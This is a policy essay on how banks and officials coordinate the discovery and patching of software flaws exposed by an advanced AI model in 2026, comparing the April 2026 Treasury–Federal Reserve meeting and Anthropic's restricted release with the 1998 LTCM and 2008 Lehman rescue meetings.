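Finding flaws is close to a best-shot game, because once one firm has found a flaw in a shared component and reported it to the maker, finding it again adds little. Suppose a thorough search costs $5 million and leads to a repair that saves each of ten banks $2 million. No bank will pay for the search on its own, although together they would gain $15 million after paying for it.

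The problem remains even if a search costs only $1.5 million. Any bank would gain by searching, but it would gain more if another bank did it. One bank may volunteer. If the banks can't agree on which one should, each may leave its decision partly to chance. If all ten search with the same probability, and none can gain by changing its own, there is a 73 percent chance that nobody searches.

The BIS's case for a joint effort rests on an argument by Aldasoro and colleagues that a firm may gain less from finding and disclosing a flaw than the whole system does, especially when many institutions share the same code or supplier. Firms may therefore search too little, which the paper calls a "direct rationale for coordinated scanning" and for sharing information. The argument justifies dividing up the work and its cost, rather than urging every bank to search harder. Heal and Kunreuther found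 that investment by some airlines in screening can lead others to invest, but that investment in knowledge, such as research, cannot spread this way because one firm's success gives the others less reason to invest. A useful meeting on this subject would therefore decide who examines which component and who pays.

A component's maker or an AI company may be better placed than any bank to search for vulnerabilities. The maker knows the component's code and can repair it, and an AI company can search with models that nobody else has. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the AI company as a player that moves before the defender and the attacker, because its release policy determines what each can use. An agreement among banks alone would leave out the AI company.

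The BIS argument that banks acting alone search too little is persuasive, but Aldasoro and colleagues do not estimate how large the shortfall is. AI is also making searches cheaper, so a large bank may soon scan important shared code without any encouragement. Repair already lags behind discovery and would then be the bigger constraint. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) raises the possibility that well-meaning researchers will gain less from reporting flaws if software makers are less likely to fix them. If ten banks scan the same open source program separately, its few volunteer maintainers may receive ten reports of one flaw. Coordinated scanning could spare them the duplicate reports, but it would do little good without people to write, test and install the patches.

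### Large banks, insurers and courts

One objection is that large banks may have enough at stake to pay for protection by themselves. Varian's free-riding result and Bank of America's spending both give this some support. *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt* (Neely, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, brought in 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 staff after Mythos Preview exposed flaws faster than the bank could patch them. Moynihan put the third-quarter cost at "a couple hundred million dollars plus", though that includes work on money-laundering controls. But JPMorganChase's Jamie Dimon compared paying AI companies for protection from AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", as PYMNTS reported in *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026).

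The objection is much stronger for finding flaws than for patching them. A large bank can pay for a search whose results help everyone, but it can't install patches on a small bank's computers. Anand, Duley and Gai (2026) therefore conclude in *Cybersecurity and financial stability* that regulation should concentrate on the most vulnerable institutions in a weakest-link game and on the most capable ones in a best-shot game.

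In their model, however, banks can also spend too much on security. A bank that spends more has less to invest elsewhere, and so has less to absorb losses if an attack succeeds. The bank spends too little if a successful attack would bring it down through a panic among its creditors, because it ignores the wider cost of disrupted payments and credit, but too much if the danger is real insolvency. A rule that made every bank spend more could therefore weaken some of them.

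Insurance does not usually correct these incentives, even when insurers charge careful firms less. An insurer normally covers its own client's losses, whoever caused them, so the discount reflects only the client's risk. In the piecemeal example, it would reflect the $2 million a bank saves itself but not the $4.5 million it saves the other nine. Kunreuther and Heal note that a single insurer covering every firm would count both, but banks buy cover from competing companies.

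Courts could make a careless bank pay for the harm it does to others. If an unpatched bank had to compensate the other nine for their $4.5 million in losses, its total cost would be $6.5 million, and it would patch. But it would be hard to prove which bank's failure caused which loss, and in 2002 Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which one firm had been held liable to another for failing to invest in protection.

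Varian adds that automatic liability does not generally work in a weakest-link game. A victim who expects full compensation has little reason to be careful, and one careless victim is enough to bring the system down. A negligence rule works better because it makes a firm pay only if it fell below a set standard of care. Every firm then has a reason to meet the standard and can expect the others to meet it too.

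A supervisor's patching deadline could have the same effect without waiting for a lawsuit. But OCC and FDIC examiners could not easily justify a deadline by pointing to the $4.5 million at stake for other banks, because the agencies' August rule does not consider systemic risk.

### The danger of identical defences

Coordination can also create the kind of weakness it is supposed to remove. If supervisors encourage every bank to use the same scanner, a flaw it misses stays open at all of them. Suppose a scanner misses one serious flaw in ten. Three scanners with unrelated errors would all miss a given flaw one time in a thousand, while three copies of the same scanner could all miss it one time in ten. Models from different companies probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit of using different scanners is smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

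Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a related argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their mathematical framework, adding more AI agents built on the same model does not reduce the risk that comes from that model. They conclude that authorities should limit dependence on any single model before trouble starts, because later monitoring can't remove that risk. Their numbers are illustrative, so supervisors can't use the framework to determine how much variety in models is enough.

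This is a good objection to requiring every bank to use the same tool, but a weaker one to coordination in general. Banks can divide up the search for vulnerabilities while using different models. They can also install an urgent patch in stages, so that a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024 does not stop all of them at once. Staging leaves some banks exposed for longer, which is a serious drawback when attackers can write an exploit within hours.

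Variety in the underlying software is more expensive. If the ten banks split evenly between two components, one flaw exposes five banks instead of ten, but finding it also helps only five, and someone has to pay for two searches. Kashyap and Wetherilt want regulators to encourage more diverse choices. They considered a tax on widely used software but saw no obvious way to implement one. They instead propose a stress test that assumes the dominant product has failed. Banks with a working fallback would pass, and banks that rely on the dominant product alone would have to make changes.

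## The Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at Treasury headquarters in Washington. The meeting was a convening, in which an authority uses its standing to bring private firms together for joint action it may not be able to order. Officials have since confirmed the meeting and its subject. Most other details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

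### The release decision

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the company's reasons. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to start fixing the flaws first. It also lacked good enough safeguards against the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to refine them on a less risky model.

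Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which many of the partners had already been using for several weeks.

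Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per participant on average. Participants could use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. But Anthropic gave only $4 million to open source groups, even though open source projects would have to check and accept many of those patches.

### What officials knew beforehand

Anthropic had confirmed on 26 March, after an accidental leak, that it was testing a model called Mythos. By the next day, fears about the model had pushed down cybersecurity companies' share prices, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*.

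*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that warnings from financial institutions earlier in the year helped persuade Bessent to take a bigger part in AI policy. The institutions had warned that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's own payment systems vulnerable. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, an average of more than $5 million each. Private systems could not take over all of that traffic if Fedwire failed.

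About a week before the announcement, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to attacks. CNBC first reported the call, and Reuters relayed the report in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Anthropic also briefed senior officials and some companies before the release, according to a source quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

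The Treasury had probably not tried the model before the meeting. Ten days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access and that a deal could be close. Some US authorities may already have had access, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Bessent was therefore probably relying at least in part on the developer's description of the model when he called in the banks.

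### Who came and what officials asked for

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) named five of the chief executives called to the meeting: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Sources in CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* said Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase was invited but could not attend. Dimon may have needed the warning least, because JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named partners.

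The others were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobbying group for the biggest lenders. A source in American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* confirmed the five names and said the meeting was added to their calendars at the last minute, but that there was "no rush to Washington". The meeting was probably at the Treasury. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury", and Bloomberg and CBS News also place it there. The American Banker article places it at the White House, with Anthropic executives present. Neither Bloomberg nor CBS News mentions anyone from Anthropic attending.

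Besides Hassett's interview, there are three on-the-record accounts of the meeting, from Bessent, a Treasury spokesperson and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The spokesperson told PYMNTS that Bessent had called the meeting to begin a coordinated approach to AI, and that the Treasury would lead more such meetings. The Federal Reserve's press office declined to comment, but Bowman confirmed later in April that the meeting had taken place. *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026) calls this type of discussion "extremely beneficial" to protecting the banks.

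These accounts differ on what the officials wanted. Hassett said they went through the risks to make sure the bankers knew about them. Bloomberg's sources said officials also wanted the banks to take precautions. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials also urged banks to try the model. According to The American Bazaar, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials told banks to review their digital security thoroughly.

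In Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), an interview from 13 April, Bessent said that the meeting "wasn't really to sound the alarm", that the press had overdramatised it, and that he had wanted the chief executives' thoughts on the way forward. A Treasury Secretary has good reason to play down such a meeting, because depositors may panic if he sounds worried about their banks. He also said in the interview that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had increased.

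### What they could not order

Powell's presence gave the warning more authority with banks, because the Federal Reserve examines them and the Treasury Secretary does not. It also helped to separate the warning from politics. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that label in court, but some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's participation signalled concern about the financial system rather than a continuation of that dispute.

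Neither official could use bank supervision to make Anthropic share its model with a particular bank. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement describes its talks with the government, but it makes wider release depend on better safeguards and does not mention official approval. If Hassett was right, the government obtained a promise from Anthropic that week, apparently in talks separate from the meeting. It is hard to tell how much difference the promise made, since Anthropic had its own reasons to wait.

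### Information, signal and commitment

A meeting like this can spread information, show how seriously the authorities take a danger, and get firms to commit to action. There is modest evidence that this one spread information. Hassett described a briefing, but Anthropic published its main findings the same day, and any bank could read them. The officials may have passed on more from their private talks with the company, though no published account describes this. The briefing probably helped most by reaching people who control budgets, who might otherwise have left the matter to their security staff.

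There is much better evidence that the meeting served as a signal. Two of the country's most senior economic officials met bank CEOs at short notice about a single software product. On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell cited the meeting's urgency as a reason for companies to pay closer attention to patching, suppliers, access controls and detection, though it added that none of these measures was new (*Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). The signal reached other companies only because someone talked to Bloomberg, which broke the story two days after the meeting.

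TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, told American Banker that banks should treat the meeting as "a legal trigger" and document their boards' response. On this view, a bank that ignores a warning from the Treasury Secretary will struggle to defend itself after a breach. Marlin has a commercial interest in banks worrying about AI security, and a private conversation does not create a legal standard. Still, an examiner or a court could reasonably ask what a bank did after such a warning, so the meeting carries some weight that a newspaper article would not.

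There is no good evidence that the meeting produced commitments. For the ten banks in the earlier patching example, a useful promise would have specified which systems to patch and by what date, and someone would have checked that each bank kept it. No published account of the 7 April meeting mentions a deadline, a shared fund or a plan to divide up the search for flaws. Two weeks later the Federal Reserve restricted the horizontal reviews that examiners could have used to compare the banks' progress. When House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to bank chiefs on 8 June, they still relied on press reports for what Bessent and Powell had told the chiefs.

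Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to Bessent on 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that he and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to the model while continuing to loosen supervision. She also noted that the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, had lost almost a third of its staff in 2025. Her criticism is more convincing about the period after the meeting than about the meeting itself. Even an ordinary rule takes about a year, so it would be unfair to expect new rules on the day of an announcement, but by June the authorities had had two months to turn the warning into a plan.

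### Firms outside the room

Regulators class every bank called to the Treasury as systemically important. Inviting only those banks is sensible for a warning that has to go out in an afternoon, but poorly suited to repairing shared infrastructure, where a small supplier or a mid-sized bank may be the weakest link. None of the published lists of attendees includes a community bank, a foreign bank, a card network, a clearing house or a software vendor. The operator of one vital payment system was present, however, since Powell headed the Federal Reserve, which runs Fedwire.

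The heads of Microsoft and Alphabet, whose companies write much of the software concerned, had been on the earlier call with Bessent and Vance. Judging by public accounts, Bessent spoke first to companies that would have to write the patches and then to banks that would have to install them, but not to both together.

On 27 April the Treasury hosted a larger meeting of banks, asset managers, insurers, market infrastructures, technology firms and regulators. It was the third event in an existing series on AI, so it was not simply a result of the 7 April meeting. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), the firms wanted more consistent rules on reporting incidents, and suggested that firms should not be punished if they report promptly. Several complained that vendors may adopt AI tools without telling the banks they serve. The firms also wanted clearer expectations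 about their suppliers' suppliers, which they largely cannot control. These requests were useful, and the last two points concern dependencies that supervisors also see poorly. But the readout records no promises by the firms themselves.

### How Anthropic allocated access

Anthropic's decisions mattered more than the Treasury's to banks that hoped to use Mythos Preview on their own systems. During JPMorganChase's earnings week in mid-April, Dimon said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Pick said Morgan Stanley was using it to look for improvements in different parts of its infrastructure. BNY was also testing it.

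By May, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY had confirmed on earnings calls that they had access to Mythos (S&P Global, 2026). *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (Starling Insights, 2026) also names Bank of America and Citigroup as reportedly having access. The timing suggests that the meeting may have helped, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic was already widening the programme, and BNY gained access although its chief executive is not among the reported attendees. Wells Fargo's chief executive is among them, but neither source lists the bank as having access.

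Foreign banks waited longer. On 16 April Anthropic's head for northern Europe said that British financial institutions would get the model within about a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). But at the end of May, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said that UK banks had still not worked out access (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A source told S&P Global that eurozone banks had no access as of 8 May. The Dutch bank ING and the Swiss bank UBS instead kept in touch with technology suppliers that were using the model, so they depended on what those suppliers found and could pass on.

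In May Anthropic relaxed its terms so that Glasswing members could share findings with community and regional banks outside the programme, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Congressman Josh Gottheimer welcomed the change, arguing that no contract should stop a company from warning others about an urgent danger, and asked OpenAI to do the same in its programme. The change probably helped small banks more than direct access would have, because a community bank that rents its software can seldom repair it. Once the bank knows of a flaw, though, it can disconnect the vulnerable system or press its vendor to fix it.

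On 2 June Anthropic added approximately 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that had started Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says they were based in more than 15 countries and most provided critical infrastructure to many others. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic listed power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware as newly represented industries. The list did not include finance, though Broadridge, which supplies technology to many financial firms, joined the same month.

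Choosing software makers ahead of their customers makes sense because the makers can repair flaws at the source. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would eventually need them.

Critics therefore objected that a private company was deciding who could defend itself. Even the US Treasury had to ask for access to the model. European regulators told the Financial Times that they lacked information about it because most of them could not test it. According to Banking Exchange, EU officials worried that American firms would see the vulnerabilities first, although Anthropic did brief the European Commission.

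Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose, and that giving the model to everyone would have given it to attackers too. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not speaking for the company, accepted that reasoning in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Restricting access was probably right, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have decided who got it. The failure of a payment operator or a mid-sized clearing bank would do more harm to others than the failure of a second large Wall Street bank, so a financial supervisor might have given one of them access first. Anthropic also had commercial ties to some of its launch partners, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold access to the model through their cloud services.

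Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might be better placed to run the work in the long term. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security teams apply to Anthropic. This gave outside defenders a clearer way to request access, but Anthropic still decided who received it. In June, a US export order had led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for several weeks, which showed that the government could interrupt access altogether.

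### Authorities in other countries

Canada acted first, when its Finance Ministry and central bank met bank executives on Friday 10 April to discuss cybersecurity. A ministry spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that Anthropic's new model was among the topics. Retail Banker International reported that British regulators were also holding discussions with major banks. The Bank of England planned to ask the heads of both banks and insurers how they were preparing, a broader group than the Americans had invited.

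Finance ministers and central bankers then arrived in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the Middle East and private credit, but Mythos Preview dominated their conversations, according to The Irish Times. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said she didn't think a framework existed for governing such models. Bailey worried that regulating too early could miss the target and distort the technology, but that it might be out of control if regulators waited too long. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was still working out the right answer.

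These authorities were in a weaker position than their American counterparts because they could tell banks to prepare, but often neither they nor the banks could test the model. An international briefing was one way to narrow that gap. Press reports cited in Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* said that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, on the model's implications for cybersecurity. The reports came before the briefing, so they establish that Anthropic was willing to talk to regulators from many countries, but not what those regulators learned. A briefing also could not replace access to the model, because a bank needs to run the model on its own code to find out where that code is weak.

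### Advertising and alarm

The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell's A.I. Anxiety* noted that some sceptics had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release as fearmongering or marketing, then cited the Treasury meeting as a sign that the concern was real. That reasoning is partly circular. If the officials relied on Anthropic's briefings, their reaction showed that they believed the company but added little evidence that it was right. Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially from having the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve tell the biggest banks how powerful its product was.

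Bessent made the problem worse a week later. At a Wall Street Journal event, he called Mythos Preview a "step function change in abilities" while arguing that America was ahead of China in AI, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. When an official warns about a product and also presents it as a national success, listeners can't tell what the warning was for. He could have reduced the confusion by talking about the type of model rather than the brand. Bloomberg reported that the meeting also covered similar models that might follow, but most of the headlines were about Mythos.

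Later evidence offers a better reply to the charge of advertising. The AI Security Institute's independent tests confirmed a real advance, and OpenAI matched it within weeks. The officials were therefore right that the danger was growing, even if they had weak independent evidence at the time.

Whether the meeting caused needless alarm depends on how much harm the alarm did. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Securities, did not think a systemic crisis was imminent, and Nitin Raina of the consultancy Thoughtworks called for "heightened focus, not alarm". In May a CNBC interviewer asked Dimon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the "freakout" was warranted. Dimon replied that cyber had been his bank's biggest risk for years, and Amodei called the risks "very real", as Fortune (2026) reported. A panic among depositors would have done serious harm, and meeting in private was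 a reasonable way to avoid one, though the story still reached the news. Overreacting would have done the banks themselves little harm, since they should already have been taking the precautions that lawyers and security experts recommended after the meeting.

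## Two rescue meetings: Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and Lehman Brothers in 2008

When Bessent and Powell called in the bank chiefs in April 2026, they were using an old method. In 1907 the banker J.P. Morgan gathered New York's leading financiers in his library to deal with a panic. In *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* (1998), Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, placed the talks over the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in the same tradition. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had just hosted those talks, in which private firms rescued the fund. Ten years later officials tried the same approach with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt. In both cases officials wanted private firms to put up money that no official could order them to pay.

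### A fund too large to sell quickly

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. LTCM, which started in 1994, looked for unusual gaps between prices that normally move together, such as those of corporate and government bonds, and bet that the gaps would close. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily to bet more. It returned about 40 percent a year in 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it gave about $2.7 billion back to investors and kept $4.8 billion, but apparently did not reduce its bets, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets.

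On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets, the price gaps widened, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August alone. That left it with $2.3 billion of capital supporting more than $125 billion of assets, so a further loss of 2 percent on those assets would have wiped it out.

Several US regulators already had some of this information. The previous winter, the Federal Reserve had surveyed large banks about their dealings with hedge funds and judged the banks' controls adequate. Bank examiners looked at how much each bank could lose after allowing for collateral, the assets a borrower hands over as security, and for LTCM that amount seemed small. The futures regulator received a report in March showing the fund's borrowing and its large positions, but saw no cause for concern. Congress's audit office,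 the General Accounting Office, found in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that none of the agencies had thought its own information important enough to share.

The New York Fed learned the extent of LTCM's trouble from the fund itself. Early in September, LTCM's partners telephoned William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, to say they were in difficulty and seeking new capital. On Friday 18 September McDonough called senior Wall Street figures about the state of the markets, and all of them brought up LTCM. That Sunday Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, visited the fund with a Treasury official, Gary Gensler. The partners showed them the main positions and estimated how much the largest counterparties (the firms on the other side of the fund's contracts) stood to lose. The positions were much bigger than anyone in the market had imagined. The Federal Reserve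 had no regulatory authority over LTCM, as McDonough (1998) told Congress, so the visit required the partners' consent. They probably gave it because their own search for capital was failing.

If LTCM had missed a payment, its counterparties could have ended their contracts and sold the collateral. Many contracts also had cross-default clauses, which treat a failure to pay one creditor as a failure to pay the others. Suppose a creditor held bonds that would fetch $100 million if it sold before everyone else and $80 million if it sold after them. It would try to sell first, and so would the rest. More than 75 counterparties would have been unwinding hundreds of billions of dollars of trades at once. It made sense for a creditor to wait only if it expected the others to wait too, as with the banks that would patch only if all the others did.

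McDonough thought the counterparties might lose several billion dollars, but he did not think that was enough reason to get involved. He was more worried about investors who had never dealt with LTCM. Forced sales would lower the value of their holdings too, and he thought some credit markets might stop working for a day or longer, which would raise borrowing costs for American businesses. He and Greenspan both said their judgment depended on how fragile markets had become since August. Greenspan thought that 18 months earlier LTCM's troubles might have had little effect on markets.

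*The Costs and Benefits of Moral Suasion* (Furfine 2002) suggests that other lenders were calmer. It studied the unsecured borrowing of the firms that later rescued LTCM. They appear to have borrowed less at the height of the crisis, but because they wanted less, not because lenders turned them away. Either lenders did not expect LTCM to bring these firms down, or they expected someone to step in. The finding does not settle whether markets would have frozen after a default, which was McDonough's main fear.

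### Two days at the New York Fed

Early on Tuesday 22 September, Fisher met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms he thought knew most about LTCM's situation. They formed three working groups. One considered taking over the fund's bond positions, another its share positions, and the third designed a joint investment by creditors. The Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. By the afternoon the first two groups had decided their plans would not work. The four firms agreed on draft terms that evening and presented them to a wider group of 13. New York Fed officials attended but left the terms to the firms.

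Just before the next morning's meeting, McDonough learned that another group of investors was about to bid for LTCM's portfolio. He confirmed this by telephone and suspended the consortium's talks, because everyone had agreed that the consortium was a last resort. The bidders gave LTCM until 12:30, and the offer lapsed. The delay was risky because the fund could have defaulted that day. But it probably made the consortium easier to form, since according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the firms agreed to pay only once they were convinced that the fund would otherwise default.

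After five more hours of talks, 14 firms agreed to invest. Eleven put in $300 million each and three put in less, for a total of about $3.6 billion. In return they got control of LTCM and 90 percent of its equity. The original owners kept 10 percent, partly to give the managers a reason to stay and help wind down the portfolio. McDonough testified that two firms declined but did not name them. *Long-Term Capital: It's a Short-Term Memory* calls Bear Stearns the "lone naysayer", so it may omit the other firm. Bear Stearns processed LTCM's trades and had already demanded collateral against possible losses on them, so it may have felt safer than the other creditors.

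Each firm had an incentive to refuse. Split equally, $3.6 billion comes to about $257 million for each of 14 firms. If one had dropped out, the other 13 could have covered its share for about $20 million each, and the firm that left would still have benefited from the rescue. But every firm could make the same calculation, and a few more refusals might have ended the deal. Because there were so few firms, each could see that its own decision mattered.

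The New York Fed offered no loan or guarantee. It supplied information about the fund, a place to meet and its standing. In *Drexel Burnham Lambert* (2007), Ben Bernanke, by then the Federal Reserve's chair, cited the Fed's credibility with large firms. McDonough said that no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone. That may be true in that nobody made a threat, but a bank that the Fed supervises could not treat the Fed's invitation like one from a fellow creditor.

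### The Lehman weekend

Lehman Brothers had about $600 billion of assets in September 2008, many of them tied to property, and depended on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. Since March, when the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, investors had seen Lehman as the next firm likely to fail. By Thursday 11 September, officials could see that Lehman would soon be unable to pay its debts.

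*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the court-appointed investigation of the bankruptcy, describes a plan that New York Fed staff had drafted the day before. Bank chiefs would get no more than two hours' notice of a meeting, to prevent leaks. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson would tell them that the government was willing to let Lehman fail. The New York Fed would decide the maximum it was prepared to lend, but keep the figure secret. Its general counsel, Thomas Baxter, told Valukas that officials wanted Wall Street to see LTCM as the model, rather than Bear Stearns.

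The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) reports in *September 2008* that Paulson told the assembled chief executives on Friday evening that the government would contribute "not a penny". Paulson and Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, gave the executives three plans to work on, according to CNN Money's *Three days that shook the world* (2008). The banks could finance a gradual sale of Lehman's assets outside bankruptcy, finance only the assets that a buyer refused to take, or prepare to contain the damage if Lehman failed. Bank of America and Barclays stayed away because both were considering buying Lehman.

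The bankers examined Lehman's books and did not believe its property valuations. According to CNN Money (2008), experts from four banks valued the property portfolio at around $25 billion, and the consortium expected to fill a gap of about $15 billion, or roughly $1 billion per bank. Some firms resented the idea of financing what Baxter, speaking to Valukas, called a "sweetheart deal" for a competitor. They agreed anyway because they feared that Lehman's collapse would hurt all of them. Paulson recalled a commitment of at least $20 billion, while Baxter (2010), in *Too Big to Fail*, put it at approximately $30 billion. The banks never finalized the structure, which may explain the difference. By either estimate, they were ready to provide far more than the LTCM consortium had.

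But the plan also required a buyer, and after Bank of America turned to Merrill Lynch on Saturday, only Barclays was left. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades from when the deal was signed until it closed, because Lehman's counterparties would otherwise keep leaving. JPMorgan Chase had given such a guarantee for Bear Stearns. British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote first, which could have taken weeks, and Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) would not waive the requirement.

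Each side blamed the other. Baxter found it "shocking" that the deal failed over the guarantee and believed that the British government did not want Barclays to buy Lehman. The FSA said that a waiver would be unprecedented, that it had heard of the guarantee only on Saturday night, and that Barclays did not really want to give it. According to the Taipei Times (2009), the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, and his counterpart at Barclays, John Varley, agreed that Saturday no deal was possible without American financial support. Britain's finance minister, Alistair Darling, later admitted blocking the purchase. Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports that Darling told Paulson he would not weaken British rules and expose taxpayers to an American bank's risks.

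The FSA's refusal was reasonable, given its job. Barclays was one of Britain's main clearing banks, and a guarantee without a clear limit could have endangered it. Christopher Cox, who headed the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Valukas that he had never found the FSA unreasonable. On Thursday, Geithner had told the FSA's chairman about the planned consortium. If American officials had raised the guarantee then, they would have had two more days to solve the problem or look for another plan.

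Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. A money market fund that held its debt lost money, investors pulled their cash out of similar funds, and industrial companies such as General Motors had trouble borrowing. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion.

### The dispute over legal power

Bernanke and Baxter argued that the Federal Reserve could not legally have saved Lehman. In an emergency it could lend to almost any company, but only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank. They said Lehman did not have enough collateral, whereas AIG could pledge its sound insurance businesses. Baxter added that the Fed had no power to replace Barclays's guarantee with an unsecured, unlimited one of its own.

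The FCIC was not convinced. The law let the Reserve Bank decide how much security was enough, and the Federal Reserve's general counsel had argued that insisting on full security would defeat the law's purpose. The Fed gave the commission no written analysis showing that Lehman's collateral was inadequate. Merrill Lynch's chief executive, John Thain, remembered discussion that weekend of the Fed's unwillingness to help, but not of whether it legally could. Days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. The commission concluded that officials had acted for several reasons, including fear of the political reaction, and had offered the legal justification afterwards.

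Baxter's legal case against the guarantee, which would have exposed taxpayers to losses on all of Lehman's trades, is persuasive. The legal case against a secured loan is weaker, especially as the New York Fed lent Lehman's American brokerage about $28 billion on the Monday night so that it could wind down. Bernanke's practical objection to a loan is stronger. He expected that lending to the parent company would only pay off the creditors who were leaving, and that Lehman would still fail and cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars. In early October, less than three weeks after Lehman failed, Congress gave the Treasury the power to issue guarantees.

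### When a rescue meeting can work

In both 1998 and 2008, officials got rival firms to promise billions of dollars within days. Those officials had several advantages that they would mostly lack in a meeting about AI and software flaws.

One condition in 1998 was that a few firms could provide everything the plan required of creditors. Fourteen firms rescued a fund with more than 75 counterparties, and it did not matter that most of the others paid nothing, because one firm's dollar was as useful as another's. But each bank has to patch its own systems, and a flaw in common software could affect thousands of banks, too many for one meeting. Officials could come closer to the 1998 conditions by inviting the few companies that make the software, though the banks would still have to install the patches.

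The creditors could also examine LTCM's books. The fund had more than 60,000 trades, but its partners could show officials the main ones in an afternoon. Lehman was harder to understand. The bankers could not agree on whether it was solvent, and the New York Fed did not realise that Lehman's London brokerage depended on the American parent for cash. Officials had hesitated that summer to request Lehman's derivatives contracts, in case the request alarmed the market.

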